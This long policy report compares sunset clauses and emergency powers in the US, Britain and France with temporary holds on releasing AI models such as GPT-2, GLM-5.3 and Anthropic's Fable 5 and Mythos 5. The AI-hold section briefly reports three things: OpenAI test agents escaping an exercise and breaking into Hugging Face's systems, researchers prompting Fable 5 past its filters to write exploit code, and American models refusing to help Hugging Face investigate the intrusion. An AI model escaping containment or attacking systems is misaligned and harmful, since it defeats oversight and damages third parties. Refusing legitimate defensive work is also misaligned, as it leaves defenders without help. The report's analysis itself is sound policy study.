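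The timetable alone doesn't explain this, since the EPA had one for lead and ignored it for decades. Under the protocol, governments already had a scheduled meeting and a binding procedure for acting on each assessment, so a worrying report could lead to new law within about a year. The technology panel's experts told governments which uses industry could give up and how soon. Only a limited number of companies made CFCs, and the largest of them expected to sell the substitutes. A fund set up in 1990 helped developing countries pay for the change, while restrictions on trade with non-members made it costly to stay outside. A treaty with the same review dates but without affordable substitutes might well have produced alarming reports but little action.

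The protocol also succeeded even though nobody could take back the CFCs already released, which stay in the atmosphere for decades. Tighter controls still worked because the damage depended on how much more people released, and because the old gases slowly break down. Published weights don't break down, and the damage they can do doesn't depend on further releases.

Governments could also measure the air to check whether the controls were working. In 2018 scientists reported that emissions of one banned CFC were rising again, and a year later researchers traced much of the increase to eastern China. Emissions fell after the authorities there acted. No similar measurement could detect private copies of Heron.

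## Do temporary emergency powers end on time?

After an attack or at the start of an epidemic, governments ask for powers that a legislature would normally refuse, and they often offer an end date in return. A hold on releasing model weights could begin the same way. If testers found that the hypothetical model Heron could break into power stations, an authority might ban its publication within days and promise to review the ban later. Several countries have made similar promises about emergency powers, some for decades.

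### A signature once a year

In the early 1970s, American senators found that four national emergencies were still in force, as Little (2025) recounts. The oldest dated from 1933. Congress responded with the National Emergencies Act of 1976, which ends every emergency after a year unless the president publishes a notice in the 90 days before the anniversary. The Act also requires Congress to consider every six months whether to end each emergency, according to The Washington Times (2023).

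President Jimmy Carter declared the oldest national emergency still in force on 14 November 1979, after Iranian students seized the American embassy in Tehran. Iran released the hostages in January 1981. President Trump renewed the emergency for another year, 47 years after it began, because relations with Iran "have not yet normalized" (The White House, *Continuation of the National Emergency With Respect to Iran*, 2026).

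The number of national emergencies in force in the United States keeps growing. There were 34 in October 2019, according to a Senate report cited by the Federation of American Scientists (2019), and 41 in June 2023. The Preamble's *Forty-Eight Emergencies and Counting* puts the number at 48. Counts differ partly because the records are untidy. Brennan Center's *Declared National Emergencies Under the National Emergencies Act* includes a second Iran emergency, from April 1980, that no president seems ever to have ended or renewed. Another emergency lapsed for two months in 2018 because the White House sent its renewal notice late.

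Most of these emergencies support economic sanctions, so renewing them is closer to routine foreign policy than to rule by decree. But a declaration also gives the president access to more than 130 special powers, according to POGO's *Fact Sheet Reforming the National Emergencies Act*. These include powers to restrict travel and close communications facilities.

Presidents have even declared emergencies to keep rules in force after the temporary law behind them expired. They did this six times between 1983 and 2001 to continue export controls. Congress passed a permanent export control law in 2018, but President Trump still renewed the last of these emergencies in August 2025.

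For decades, Congress ignored its duty under the National Emergencies Act to meet every six months and consider whether to end each emergency. In the 1980s, a company hurt by the trade embargo on Nicaragua argued that the emergency behind the embargo had ended because Congress had never met to consider it. A federal appeals court rejected this argument in 1987. The Act sets no consequence for a missed review, so the emergency continued.

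### Why Congress struggles to end one

Under the 1976 Act, Congress could originally end an emergency by a majority vote in each house, without the president's agreement. In 1983 the Supreme Court ruled in *INS v. Chadha* that Congress cannot change people's legal rights by its own vote. Both houses must pass a measure and send it to the president, who may veto it.

In 1985, Congress amended the emergencies law to fit the ruling. If the president vetoes a resolution to end an emergency, Congress now needs two-thirds of both houses to override the veto. Presidents rarely want to end emergencies they have just declared, so a simple majority in Congress is usually no longer enough to end one.

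The first real test of Congress's power to end an emergency came in 2019, after President Trump declared one to pay for a border wall that Congress had refused to fund. Both houses voted twice to end it, and he vetoed both resolutions. In the first Senate vote, 59 of 100 senators voted to end the emergency. Under the original National Emergencies Act, the first House and Senate votes would have ended it without the president's signature.

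Congress has ended an emergency when the president didn't resist. President Biden signed a resolution ending the COVID-19 emergency in April 2023, about a month before he had planned to end it. In February 2026 the House passed *H. J. Res. 72* (2026), which would end an emergency that President Trump had used to justify tariffs on Canada. The resolution went to a Senate committee the next day. Nine days after the House vote, the Supreme Court ruled that the emergency law behind those tariffs didn't authorise tariffs. The president cancelled the tariffs but kept the emergencies, according to Thomson Reuters.

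Some members of Congress want emergencies to end by default. The *Article One Act* (Office of Rep. Roy, 2026) would end an emergency after 30 days unless Congress passed a resolution approving it. A 2019 Senate version had 18 Republican co-sponsors, but it exempted emergencies declared under the main sanctions law, which make up most of the list of emergencies.

The American record is a reason not to let the official who imposed a hold on Heron renew it alone. The official could renew the hold with almost no effort by signing a notice once a year, but releasing a model that later causes harm could end their career.

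### What surveillance deadlines changed

Congress has had to vote to renew its main surveillance powers, and these deadlines have led to more changes. Section 215 of the USA PATRIOT Act, passed six weeks after the attacks of 11 September 2001, let the FBI ask a secret court to order businesses to hand over records for terrorism and spying investigations. Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act (FISA), passed in 2008, lets agencies collect the messages of foreigners abroad from American companies without a separate court order for each target. Agencies also collect Americans' messages to those foreigners, and the FBI can search them.

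| Power | Deadline | What Congress did | What changed in the law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Section 215 | End of 2005 | Extended it twice for a few weeks, then renewed it in March 2006 | Businesses could challenge orders in court, and the FBI needed senior approval to seek library or medical records |
| Section 215 | End of 2009 | Extended it four times by May 2011 | Nothing |
| Section 215 | June 2015 | Let it lapse briefly, then renewed it | The government could no longer collect phone records in bulk |
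| Section 215 | December 2019 | Extended it for three months, then let it lapse in March 2020 | A much narrower power from before 2001 returned |
| Section 702 | End of 2012 | Renewed it for five years | Nothing |
| Section 702 | End of 2017 | Renewed it in January 2018 | The FBI needed a court order to read the results of some searches in ordinary criminal cases |
| Section 702 | End of 2023 | Extended it for four months, then renewed it for two years | Congress made 56 changes, including limits on FBI searches |
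| Section 702 | April 2026 | Extended it twice, then let it lapse in June | The power ended, but existing authorisations continued |

The 2015 reform is the best evidence that a deadline can matter. In May 2006, two months after Congress had renewed section 215, the secret court allowed the National Security Agency (NSA) to use it to collect records of almost every phone call in the United States. Few members of Congress knew this when they voted for the later extensions. Senator Ron Wyden, who knew, warned colleagues in 2011 that the public would be angry to learn how the government was interpreting the law, but secrecy rules stopped him from explaining why.

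Edward Snowden, a former NSA contractor, revealed the programme in 2013. In May 2015 a federal appeals court ruled that section 215 had never authorised it. When the deadline arrived a few weeks later, Senate leaders wanted to renew the power unchanged but couldn't get the votes, and Congress ended bulk collection instead. The deadline made legislators act on the leak and the ruling. At earlier deadlines, Congress had extended the power four times without any public debate about its largest use.

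A review of Heron could fail in the same way if only the developer and a few officials saw the test results. Some of those results would have to stay secret, but legislators or judges would need enough access to know what they were renewing.

The 2020 lapse had less effect than it appeared to. The NSA had already abandoned the smaller phone-records programme that replaced bulk collection, after technical problems gave it records it wasn't entitled to. The FBI could also keep using the old section 215 for investigations that began before the lapse. The House and Senate passed different renewal bills, President Trump threatened a veto, and Congress never restored the power.

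### The lapse of section 702

Congressional leaders had more trouble renewing section 702 in 2026. In April the House rejected both a five-year renewal and the 18-month one the president wanted, then agreed to ten more days, according to New Hampshire Public Radio's *Congress extends controversial surveillance powers for 10 days* (2026). On 29 April it passed a three-year renewal with new conditions, but the Senate declined to take it up. Both houses then settled on another 45 days, which the House approved 261 to 111, according to The Washington Times (2026). CyberScoop's *Congress kicks the can down the road on surveillance law (again)* (2026) calls such extensions "a regular ritual for the Hill".

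Meanwhile, President Trump chose Bill Pulte, a housing official loyal to him, to run the office that oversees the intelligence agencies. Democratic support for renewal collapsed, according to *Establishment Dems Want to Renew Trump’s Domestic Spy Powers Before New Congress* (Sledge, 2026). On 11 June the House failed to pass another short extension and left for recess. Section 702 lapsed the next day, for the first time since 2008.

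Surveillance under Section 702 continued after Congress let the statute expire. The secret court approves the programme for a year at a time, and it had last done so on 17 March 2026. The Congressional Research Service's *The Impact of FISA Section 702’s Repeal* (2026) explains that existing orders stay valid until their own end dates. Companies must still hand over data and still have legal protection when they do. The court had settled a similar question in 2008, when it ruled against Yahoo, which had refused to obey an order issued under an earlier law that had since lapsed.

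The agencies can therefore keep collecting until March 2027. If Congress does nothing before then, the agencies will generally have to persuade the court that each target is a foreign power or its agent. They had 349,823 targets in 2025, so they would probably lose most of the programme.

A similar arrangement would suit a hold on Heron. If the law authorising holds lapsed because legislators were quarrelling over something else, the authority couldn't impose new holds, but the hold on Heron would run until its own end date. The hold would have to be limited, though, because an indefinite one would remove any pressure on the legislature to decide.

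Baratta (2026) reports in *Intelligence Hawks Plot to Sneak Through Warrantless Spying* that senior members of both parties were trying in November to restore section 702 through the annual defence bill. Their opponents wanted the FBI to get a warrant before searching for Americans' messages, and some preferred to wait for the new Congress in January. The deadline gives an advantage to whoever can attach the renewal to a bill that Congress has to pass.

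Brookings' *A key intelligence law expires in April* (2026) described the deadline as an opportunity for Congress to oversee the programme more actively. The 2024 renewal offers some support for that view. FBI searches for Americans' data fell from 119,383 in 2022 to 7,413 in 2025, according to *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026). But the FBI had begun tightening its own rules before the 2024 law, so the renewal can't explain the whole fall. CyberScoop's *The surveillance law Congress can’t quit* (2026) reports that supporters and critics disagree about how to interpret the numbers.

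### Britain's temporary terrorism laws

On 21 November 1974, bombs in two Birmingham pubs killed 21 people. Eight days later the Prevention of Terrorism (Temporary Provisions) Act became law, with no votes against it in the House of Commons. The Act allowed police to hold terrorism suspects for up to seven days without charge, and ministers to ban people from travelling between Northern Ireland and the rest of the United Kingdom.

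The Act was to last six months unless Parliament renewed it. Parliament renewed it twice, then replaced it with new versions in 1976, 1984 and 1989 that needed renewal every year. The renewal debates usually lasted a few hours at most. Members could approve or reject the government's order but couldn't amend it, so a member who objected only to the travel bans had to vote against the whole package. Lord Jellicoe, who reviewed the law for the government in 1983, thought the word "temporary" should be removed from its title, but the government kept it.

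The Labour Party voted against renewal for much of the 1980s and early 1990s, and Conservative ministers accused it of being soft on terrorism. This made each vote a test of loyalty, which can't have encouraged careful review of the evidence. When the European Court of Human Rights ruled in 1988 that Britain was holding suspects too long without bringing them before a judge, the government opted out of the relevant obligation instead of changing the law.

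Parliament did drop some powers at renewal. A new Labour government let the travel bans lapse in 1998, when the conflict in Northern Ireland was close to a settlement. Two years later the Terrorism Act 2000 made most of the remaining powers permanent. It also required a judge, rather than a minister, to approve longer detention, which gave suspects a better safeguard than the temporary laws had provided through a quarter of a century of renewals.

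### The Coronavirus Act

The Coronavirus Act 2020 went through Parliament almost as fast. The Commons passed it in a day, again without a vote. The Act had a two-year limit, and members would vote every six months on whether to continue its temporary powers.

Members voted to keep the powers by 330 to 24 in September 2020, after a 90-minute debate, and by 484 to 76 in March 2021. In October 2021 they agreed to keep them without a formal vote. As with the terrorism laws, members could only keep or reject all the powers together.

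The first of these votes still led to a concession. After dozens of Conservative members threatened to rebel, the government promised that, where possible, the Commons would vote on major national restrictions before they took effect. Five weeks later, members voted on the second English lockdown before it began.

Ministers also retired some powers early, including one that let the police detain people who might be infectious. Ministers dropped that power in 2021, after prosecutors reviewed the charges brought under it and found that the police and courts had been misusing it. Most of the remaining temporary powers expired in March 2022.

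This is a much better record than that of the terrorism laws, but the Act's two-year limit isn't the only reason. By 2022 most adults had been vaccinated and voters were tired of restrictions, while the threat of terrorism had no comparable end. The limit also didn't apply to the most intrusive measures, because ministers ordered the lockdowns under a 1984 public health act that had no expiry date.

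A hold imposed because of software flaws could end as the Coronavirus Act did, once companies had fixed the flaws, but one imposed for fear of biological weapons might last as long as the terrorism laws.

### France makes its emergency permanent

French law comes close to what American reformers want. Under a 1955 law, a state of emergency declared by the government ends after 12 days unless parliament votes to extend it. President François Hollande declared one on the night of 13 November 2015, as gunmen and suicide bombers killed 130 people in and around Paris. Police could then search homes without a judge's approval, and officials could confine people to their homes.

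Parliament approved the first three-month extension a week later, by 551 votes to 6 in the National Assembly. In an interview on 14 July 2016, Hollande said he would let the emergency end later that month. That evening a man drove a lorry into a crowd in Nice and killed 86 people, and parliament extended the emergency for another six months. It approved six extensions in all, and the emergency lasted almost two years.

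France's state of emergency ended on 1 November 2017, two days after President Emmanuel Macron signed milder versions of its main powers into ordinary law. Police now needed a judge's permission to search a home. Officials could still confine a suspect to a town, but no longer to a house. These powers were also due to expire, at the end of 2020, but Parliament extended them to July 2021 and then made them permanent.

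Requiring a vote of approval therefore doesn't guarantee much on its own. As with the fentanyl ban, few legislators wanted to be blamed for letting the powers lapse. But when France moved the powers into ordinary law, lawmakers had to justify each one separately and accepted limits on it. France might have kept the full powers much longer if renewing the emergency had required only a president's signature.

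### A limit of 150 days

Some powers have a time limit that the official using them can't extend. When the Supreme Court struck down President Trump's emergency tariffs on 20 February 2026, he turned to section 122 of the Trade Act of 1974. That section lets a president tax imports when the country has a serious balance-of-payments problem, meaning roughly that too much money is flowing abroad. The tax can last only 150 days unless Congress extends it.

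The new 10 percent tariff began on 24 February and was due to end on 24 July, according to White & Case's *Trump Administration Imposes 10% Section 122 Tariff* (2026). A week before the deadline, Wiseman's *Trump administration races the clock to rebuild US tariff wall* (2026) reported that Congress was unlikely to extend the tariff, with elections coming and voters unhappy about prices. Congress did not extend it, and the tariff ended on time.

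Importers got little relief, because the day before the deadline the administration announced tariffs on 60 countries under section 301 of the same Act (Datoc, *Trump reimposes new tariffs on 60 countries based on forced labor laws*, 2026). ABC News' *Trump imposes double-digit tariffs on dozens of countries* (2026) reports rates of 10 percent or more. S&P Global's *Picture this* (2026) lists two other laws that let the president add or change tariffs without asking Congress.

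The limit still meant that the administration had to give reasons a court could examine. Section 122 had let the president tax imports from nearly every country at once, but section 301 requires the government to investigate a country and find that its trade practices are unfair. Section 301 tariffs also end after four years unless an American industry that benefits from them asks for an extension, as one usually will.

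A 150-day limit on holding back Heron would be just as easy to get around if the authority could then ban publication under another law, such as export controls. The limit would have to cover every law that allowed a hold. Otherwise, its main effect would be to change which law the authority cited.

### Does an end date buy consent?

Critics say that sunset clauses help governments pass emergency laws that legislators would otherwise reject, and that renewal becomes routine once a law is in force. The 2024 renewal of section 702 fits the first criticism. After a group of Republicans blocked a five-year renewal, House leaders cut the term to two years, and the House passed the bill within days. An amendment to add a warrant requirement failed on a tie of 212 to 212.

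Something similar happened in Britain in March 2005, when the government wanted to restrict the movements of terrorism suspects it couldn't prosecute. The House of Lords repeatedly demanded an expiry date, and the two houses argued in a sitting that lasted more than 30 hours. The Lords gave way after ministers promised that Parliament would have another chance to change the law. Parliament renewed the powers every year until it replaced them in 2011.

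But some emergency laws would have passed without an end date. The Senate approved the PATRIOT Act by 98 votes to 1. Dick Armey, a Republican leader in the House, had insisted on expiry dates for some of its powers. If he hadn't, section 215 might still allow bulk collection. The objection that sunset clauses win support for laws that would otherwise fail is most convincing when a vote is close. When legislators are frightened enough to pass almost anything, a law's critics lose very little by accepting an expiry date, and they gain a second chance to challenge the law.

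In *Sunset Clauses and Counterterrorism Legislation* (2013), legal scholar John Ip compares counter-terrorism laws and treats an expiry date as an opportunity for review that legislators may or may not take. Antonios Kouroutakis, who traces sunset clauses through British history in *The Constitutional Value of Sunset Clauses* (2017), is more favourable, arguing that they can help a parliament keep control of the executive.

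The surveillance renewals partly support Kouroutakis. Congress changed the law at five of the eight deadlines in the table, if the 2020 lapse counts as a change. But the number of changes is a poor measure of their importance, and the most important one followed a leak and a court ruling. Congress renewed the law unchanged when most legislators had no new information or too few were willing to block the bill.

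Opponents of emergency laws may also have better evidence of harm than critics of a hold on Heron would. People the French police searched could describe what had happened to them, and some won in court. Researchers and companies that never got to use Heron would find it harder to show what they had missed.

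## What happened when AI developers or governments held models back for a time?

The best-known holds on AI models have been short, whereas legislatures have kept some emergency powers in force for decades. OpenAI's first hold lasted almost nine months, and several more recent ones lasted less than a month. Developers imposed most of these holds on their own models. The main exception came in June 2026, when the US government restricted two models that Anthropic had already released.

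### GPT-2 in four sizes

On 14 February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a model that could write several paragraphs of plausible text. The company had trained the model in four sizes but published the weights of only the smallest, because it feared people would use the larger ones to write fake news, impersonate others and produce spam. It set no date for releasing the rest, but promised to discuss its strategy again in six months.

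OpenAI published the second size of GPT-2 in May, the third in August and the largest, with 1.5 billion weights, on 5 November, 264 days after the announcement. In the meantime it looked for misuse of the smaller versions and let outside researchers test the larger ones. Researchers at Cornell University asked people to rate the credibility of the model's articles. The largest version scored 6.91 out of 10 and the next largest 6.72, so publishing the largest probably did little to make deception easier. A team at the Middlebury Institute found that extremists could train GPT-2 to write propaganda. OpenAI also built a detector that recognised about 95 percent of the largest version's text, but considered the detector too unreliable to use alone.

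In August two computer science graduates from Brown University published their own copy of the largest version, which they had trained using about $50,000 worth of computing. OpenAI kept its own weights private for another ten weeks, even though anyone could already download a model of that size. In November it reported that it had found no strong evidence of misuse, but accepted that it couldn't know of every threat. It had also concluded that laboratories could coordinate their releases, though with difficulty.

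*Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026) calls GPT-2 the canonical example of using time as a policy instrument. Releasing the small versions first produced evidence before the final decision, but a lack of misuse is hard to interpret. The small versions may have been too weak to interest criminals, which would make their record weak evidence about the largest one.

### OpenAI's delay in 2025

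OpenAI didn't publish another language model's weights for more than five years. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, planned to release some in June 2025, but postponed the release because his researchers had made an unexpected advance. On 11 July, days before the new launch date, he postponed it again for more safety tests and a review of high-risk areas. He didn't know how long these would take. One reason he gave for caution was that published weights can't be taken back.

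In the most important test, OpenAI imitated a well-equipped attacker by training gpt-oss-120b, the larger of its two models, to be as good as possible at biology and hacking. The model stayed below the level of capability that OpenAI's safety policy calls "high". OpenAI also found that it added little compared with open-weight models that were already public. OpenAI published both models on 5 August, 25 days after the second postponement.

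This test suited a decision on weights better than most of the GPT-2 tests, because it measured what someone could do after removing the safeguards. OpenAI also had a threshold, so a bad result could have stopped the release. But it wrote the threshold, ran the test and judged the result itself, although outside experts reviewed the method. Safety may not have been the only thing affecting the release date, since OpenAI launched its new flagship model, GPT-5, two days later.

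### Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3

The Chinese company Moonshot published the weights of its model Kimi K3 11 days after launching it in 2026. Moonshot probably wasn't waiting for safety tests. When Z.ai delayed its model GLM-5.3 that August, Gabriel Wagner of Concordia AI said Z.ai was the first Chinese laboratory he knew of to publicly justify such a delay on safety grounds, according to eWeek's *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* (2026). A delay of a week or two also benefits the developer commercially, because customers who want the new model must pay the developer until other companies can host it.

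Z.ai launched GLM-5.3 on 14 August and said it would hold back the weights for two weeks while it tested and strengthened the model's safeguards. The company was worried about hacking. It had trained the model to find flaws in software, as Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* reports, but the model's ability to turn those flaws into working attacks grew faster than the company expected. Z.ai's model card, *GLM-5.3*, gives a score of 54.4 percent on a test of writing such attacks, up from 24.4 percent for the previous version. The best American models scored between 76 and 78 percent.

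During the hold, customers could use GLM-5.3 on Z.ai's servers, but only vetted security partners could use its most sensitive hacking features. Z.ai also published a list of 2,436 flaws that its models had found in 269 open-source projects.

The weights came out on time or slightly early. Z.ai's post about the release is dated 28 August, exactly two weeks after launch, while *GLM-5.3*, by the Italian IT company noze, dates the files to 25 August. The licence closely follows the MIT licence, which lets people use, change and sell software almost without restriction, but Z.ai added one condition. Before using GLM-5.3 commercially, a company that sells access to models and has annual revenue above $10 billion, counting its affiliates, must pass a security review by Z.ai, which decides what the review covers.

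That clause gives Z.ai some control over the largest cloud companies after publication. It doesn't affect most businesses or a criminal with rented chips. Z.ai also released a smaller version, GLM-5.3-Flash, under the plain MIT licence. By 2 September people had downloaded the main model 94,403 times and Flash 441,348 times.

Z.ai could have stopped the release after a bad test result, since nobody else had to agree. But the model card reports scores without naming any result that would have kept the weights private, and Z.ai had announced the release date before the tests were finished. Under the framework it wrote with Concordia AI, the release of any model in the red zone would be suspended. However, a company that has promised customers the weights in two weeks will find it embarrassing to delay them.

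Two weeks was also very little time for defenders. Software companies often get 90 days to fix a flaw before its discoverer publishes the details, and many of their customers then take longer to install the fix. Strengthening the model's refusals helped only with people who didn't remove them.

People disagree about whether a longer hold would have prevented much harm. Greg Brockman, president of OpenAI, which competes with Z.ai, warned three days after the launch that open-weight models this good at hacking would probably make the threat grow much faster. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* sets his warning beside a joint American and British test of Kimi K3 in July. In all 41 exploit-writing tasks, Kimi K3 failed to achieve the most serious result, which was running code of its own choosing on the target. The strongest closed models, with their safeguards off, achieved it in 20 tasks on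 average. But GLM-5.3 scored well above Kimi K3 in Z.ai's own tests, so Kimi K3's result offers only limited reassurance.

Holding such models back also makes defenders' work harder. When OpenAI's test agents escaped from an exercise and broke into Hugging Face's systems, American models refused to help Hugging Face investigate because their safeguards flagged the work as suspicious, so the company used the open-weight GLM-5.2 instead.

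### The order against Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Anthropic had been holding back its best hacking models before the government stepped in. Earlier in 2026, through Project Glasswing, it gave the first Mythos model only to trusted organisations, for defending software. On 9 June it released two versions of a newer model. Mythos 5, which had fewer safeguards, again went to selected partners. Fable 5 went to everyone, with filters that blocked requests for help with hacking. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company had doubled the staff working on those safeguards in the month before launch.

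The Trump administration had tried to persuade Anthropic to pause the release, an official told Axios (*Scoop*, 2026). On 12 June, three days after the launch, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent the letter that led Anthropic to switch off both models worldwide. According to NewsTimes' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), the letter required a licence, "until further notice", to give any foreign person access. The order would last until the Commerce Department sent another letter changing or cancelling it, so the department could prolong it by doing nothing.

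Lutnick's letter didn't explain the danger. Anthropic believed the government had learned of a way to get around Fable 5's filters. The official who spoke to Axios said the models had to stay locked until the government had strengthened its own security, perhaps within a few weeks. The reason mattered to Anthropic because it could repair a filter but couldn't make the government's computers safer. In July, Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the department's export control bureau, told Congress that officials had evaluated the risks of spreading the model and that no review by other departments was required (S&P Global, 2026).

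Anthropic traced the order to a report by researchers at Amazon, who had prompted Fable 5 into identifying several software flaws and writing code to show how an attacker could exploit one of them. Anthropic repeated the exercise with other models. Several less capable models found the same flaws, and every model it tried, including Kimi K2.7, an earlier Moonshot model, could write the same demonstration. If that is right, the reported technique added almost no risk. Anthropic had an obvious interest in that conclusion, but it named the models it had used.

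Anthropic nevertheless trained a new filter that blocked the technique in more than 99 percent of cases but also refused more harmless coding requests. Government researchers at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested the old and new safeguards and, according to Anthropic, considered both extraordinarily strong. If they did, it is hard to see why a weakness in the old safeguards justified shutting off the model for everyone.

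More than 80 security executives and experts also quickly signed an open letter against the order, according to Cyber Security News' *U.S. Commerce Dept Imposes Export Controls*. They could describe what they had lost because they'd had the models for three days. The National Security Agency also lost access to a model it was using.

On 26 June Lutnick let about 100 organisations use Mythos 5 again, as Nextgov's *US to lift export controls on key Anthropic models* reports. In his letter he credited Anthropic with "significant progress", according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). On 30 June he withdrew the controls on both models, 18 days after imposing them. In return Anthropic promised to look for security risks and report them, disclose malicious use, and work with the government on how it releases current and future models. The department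 kept the right to restore the controls if Anthropic broke these promises or circumstances changed, according to Baran (2026), in *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*.

These promises go well beyond repairing one filter. Anthropic also offered government testers early access to its most advanced models and substantial computing power. It might have offered much of this anyway, since it had worked with government testers for nearly two years. But a company whose flagship product is switched off indefinitely is poorly placed to refuse. Kysar's worry that politicians will use renewals to extract support applies even more to an order with no end date, because the official can start bargaining on the first day.

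The order also affected other developers. On the day it was partly lifted, OpenAI said it would initially limit its GPT-5.6 models to a small group of partners, at the government's request. It called this a short-term step and said it didn't want government review of access to become the norm. Kessler later told Congress that companies now knew his bureau had tools to limit the spread of their models if they didn't follow the new, officially voluntary arrangement for showing the government their models before release.

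### Did the Commerce Department have the power?

The letter was an "is informed" notice, which tells one company that it needs a licence for certain exports. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) describes the two legal grounds the letter cited. The first is section 4817(b)(1) of the Export Control Reform Act, which allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The second is section 744.22(b) of the export regulations, which covers items that might reach military intelligence agencies in countries such as China and Russia.

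Neither ground fits the order well. The intelligence rule concerns particular countries, but the order covered foreigners everywhere, including Anthropic's foreign employees in the United States. Both grounds also apply only if giving someone access to a model counts as exporting it. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* argues that it probably doesn't, because a user gets answers to prompts but never sees the weights or the code.

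The government could reply that a rival can copy much of a model's ability by training another model on its answers. The Harvard essay compares this with compiled software, the form of a program that a computer runs, from which a skilled engineer can sometimes reconstruct the original code. Yet the regulations don't treat giving compiled software to a foreigner in the United States as an export, so the mere possibility of copying a model seems too weak a reason to treat access to it as an export.

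In an 18 June letter published by Rep. Liccardo's office (2026), members of Congress asked the department how it distinguished between advanced models and what guidance developers could rely on. On 23 June an Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the order. The government withdrew the order a week later, and courts often dismiss challenges to orders that no longer apply. An authority that uses short, informal holds may therefore rarely have to defend them in court.

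### From hosted models to weights

The government would be on firmer legal ground if it restricted weights. According to the Harvard essay, access to weights is probably a release of technology, which the export rules cover. The letter also barred Anthropic from sending the models themselves abroad, so the company could not legally have published their weights. But the rules exempt software that is already widely available, so a government that waited until after publication might lose its legal power to restrict the weights as well as its practical control over them.

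An order sent three days after launch, like the one in June, would come too late for an open-weight model. Anthropic persuaded the government to lift that order partly by adding a filter, which works because every request passes through Anthropic's servers. Anyone running a published model could leave the filter out, so a hold on weights would need to end for some other reason, such as a test showing that the model is safe without its filters, or the arrival of equally capable substitutes.

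Anthropic's method of comparing a model with others would be useful in such a review. An authority could give the hypothetical model Heron the same tasks as several open-weight models and see whether it did anything they couldn't. The authority should choose the tasks carefully, because Anthropic's finding that weaker models could reproduce one report's results doesn't show what else Mythos 5 could do.

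### Ending on a date or on a condition

On 30 November 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced several self-imposed delays. The company has paused the general release of new frontier models until its misuse filters improve. It has also postponed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, to January, so that it can improve security and alignment. As an experiment, it will wait 14 days before using each new frontier model in research on making AI more capable. Amodei said no incident had prompted the delays.

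The 14-day wait ends on a set date, while the pause on general release lasts until a condition is met. Of the earlier holds justified on safety or security grounds, some also had an end date and others a condition.

| Hold | Length | End announced at the start | What ended it |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, largest version | 264 days | None, but a discussion after six months | OpenAI found no strong evidence of misuse |
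| OpenAI's open-weight models, 2025 | 25 days | When extra tests were finished | Results below OpenAI's own threshold |
| GLM-5.3 | 11 to 14 days | After two weeks | Z.ai published on or before the promised date |
| Fable 5 and Mythos 5 order | 18 days | None | A new filter and promises to the government |
| Anthropic's pause on general release | Announced November 2026 | When misuse filters improve | Still in force in early December |

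A release date is easy to check. Security teams knew when GLM-5.3 would become public and could prepare for it. But a date doesn't indicate how dangerous the model will be when it is released. Similarly, in Commey's model of early access for defenders, a head start works only if defenders install their protection before attackers get the model or a substitute.

A condition for ending a hold tracks the danger more closely than a fixed date does, if someone defines the condition. OpenAI had a defined threshold in 2025, so its staff could tell whether the model had passed. "Until misuse filters improve" could mean almost anything unless Anthropic says by how much and who will measure it. Competition will probably keep a company from waiting too long, because it loses customers every week it waits, but it may also lead the company to decide too soon that the filters have improved enough. Government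 officials have the opposite incentive, because the public could blame them for lifting a hold too early.

In each of these cases, whoever imposed the hold could extend it without anyone else's agreement. Outsiders tested some of the models but had no vote on the holds. American presidents renew national emergencies in much the same way. Holds on AI models have been shorter than those emergencies, probably because developers wanted to sell their models and, in June, Anthropic's customers wanted the government to lift its hold on Fable 5.

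### How much can these cases prove?

Every completed hold in the table ended in release, but the sample is badly skewed. Developers that never intend to publish a model's weights seldom announce a hold, so the cases come mostly from companies that had already decided to release something. They are therefore little evidence of whether temporary holds stay temporary, or of what would happen if an authority banned a developer from publishing a model that the authority considered dangerous.

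These cases also can't show how much harm the holds prevented, because nobody can observe what criminals would have done with GPT-2 in the spring of 2019 or with GLM-5.3 two weeks sooner. The models also had very different abilities. GPT-2 wrote convincing paragraphs, whereas Mythos 5 could attack software better than nearly any human expert.

The cases are better evidence about practical matters, such as whether developers can sell hosted access while they keep weights private (they can) and whether outsiders can do useful tests in that time (they can). The GPT-2 copy also shows that a hold can continue after it has stopped serving its purpose. But no developer or government in these cases has had to decide whether to renew an expiring hold on weights after a clearly bad test result. American states' sunset reviews and Europe's drug renewals give more evidence about that decision than anything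 AI developers have done so far.

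## Which AI rules already carry an expiry or review date?

Governments have put expiry or review dates in several AI rules, but none of the main rules in the United States, the European Union, California or China sets an end date for a hold on releasing a particular model's weights. Most of the dates are deadlines for officials to review a definition or a whole law. Other rules have no date but change when somebody releases a stronger model.

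### Thirty days for the government

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026), on 2 June 2026, ten days before the order that shut off Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Order 14409 gave officials 60 days to design a voluntary arrangement under which developers can let the government examine a "covered frontier model" for up to 30 days before sharing it with other trusted partners. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models qualify, based on classified tests of their hacking abilities.

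The 30-day limit applies to the government. Once it passes, the developer can publish the model whatever the testers found, because the order does not authorise officials to require a licence to do so. An earlier draft allowed up to 90 days, and some industry officials wanted 14, according to BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026). Thirty days is about twice as long as Z.ai held back GLM-5.3.

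The order itself has no expiry or review date. Officials must "maintain" the classified tests, which presumably means updating them, but the order sets no schedule for this. It also gives nobody a right to enforce it in court, so outsiders couldn't sue over a neglected update the way the Missouri environmentalists did over the lead limit.

Officials showed companies the resulting framework on 4 August. It covers only closed models with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks, and defines neither term clearly, Axios reported. It states that nothing in it restricts open models after release. During a review, only a few employees may use the model, and the developer must log who does. Officials encouraged companies to submit models that were almost ready for release, which makes the tests more realistic but leaves less time to fix any problems.

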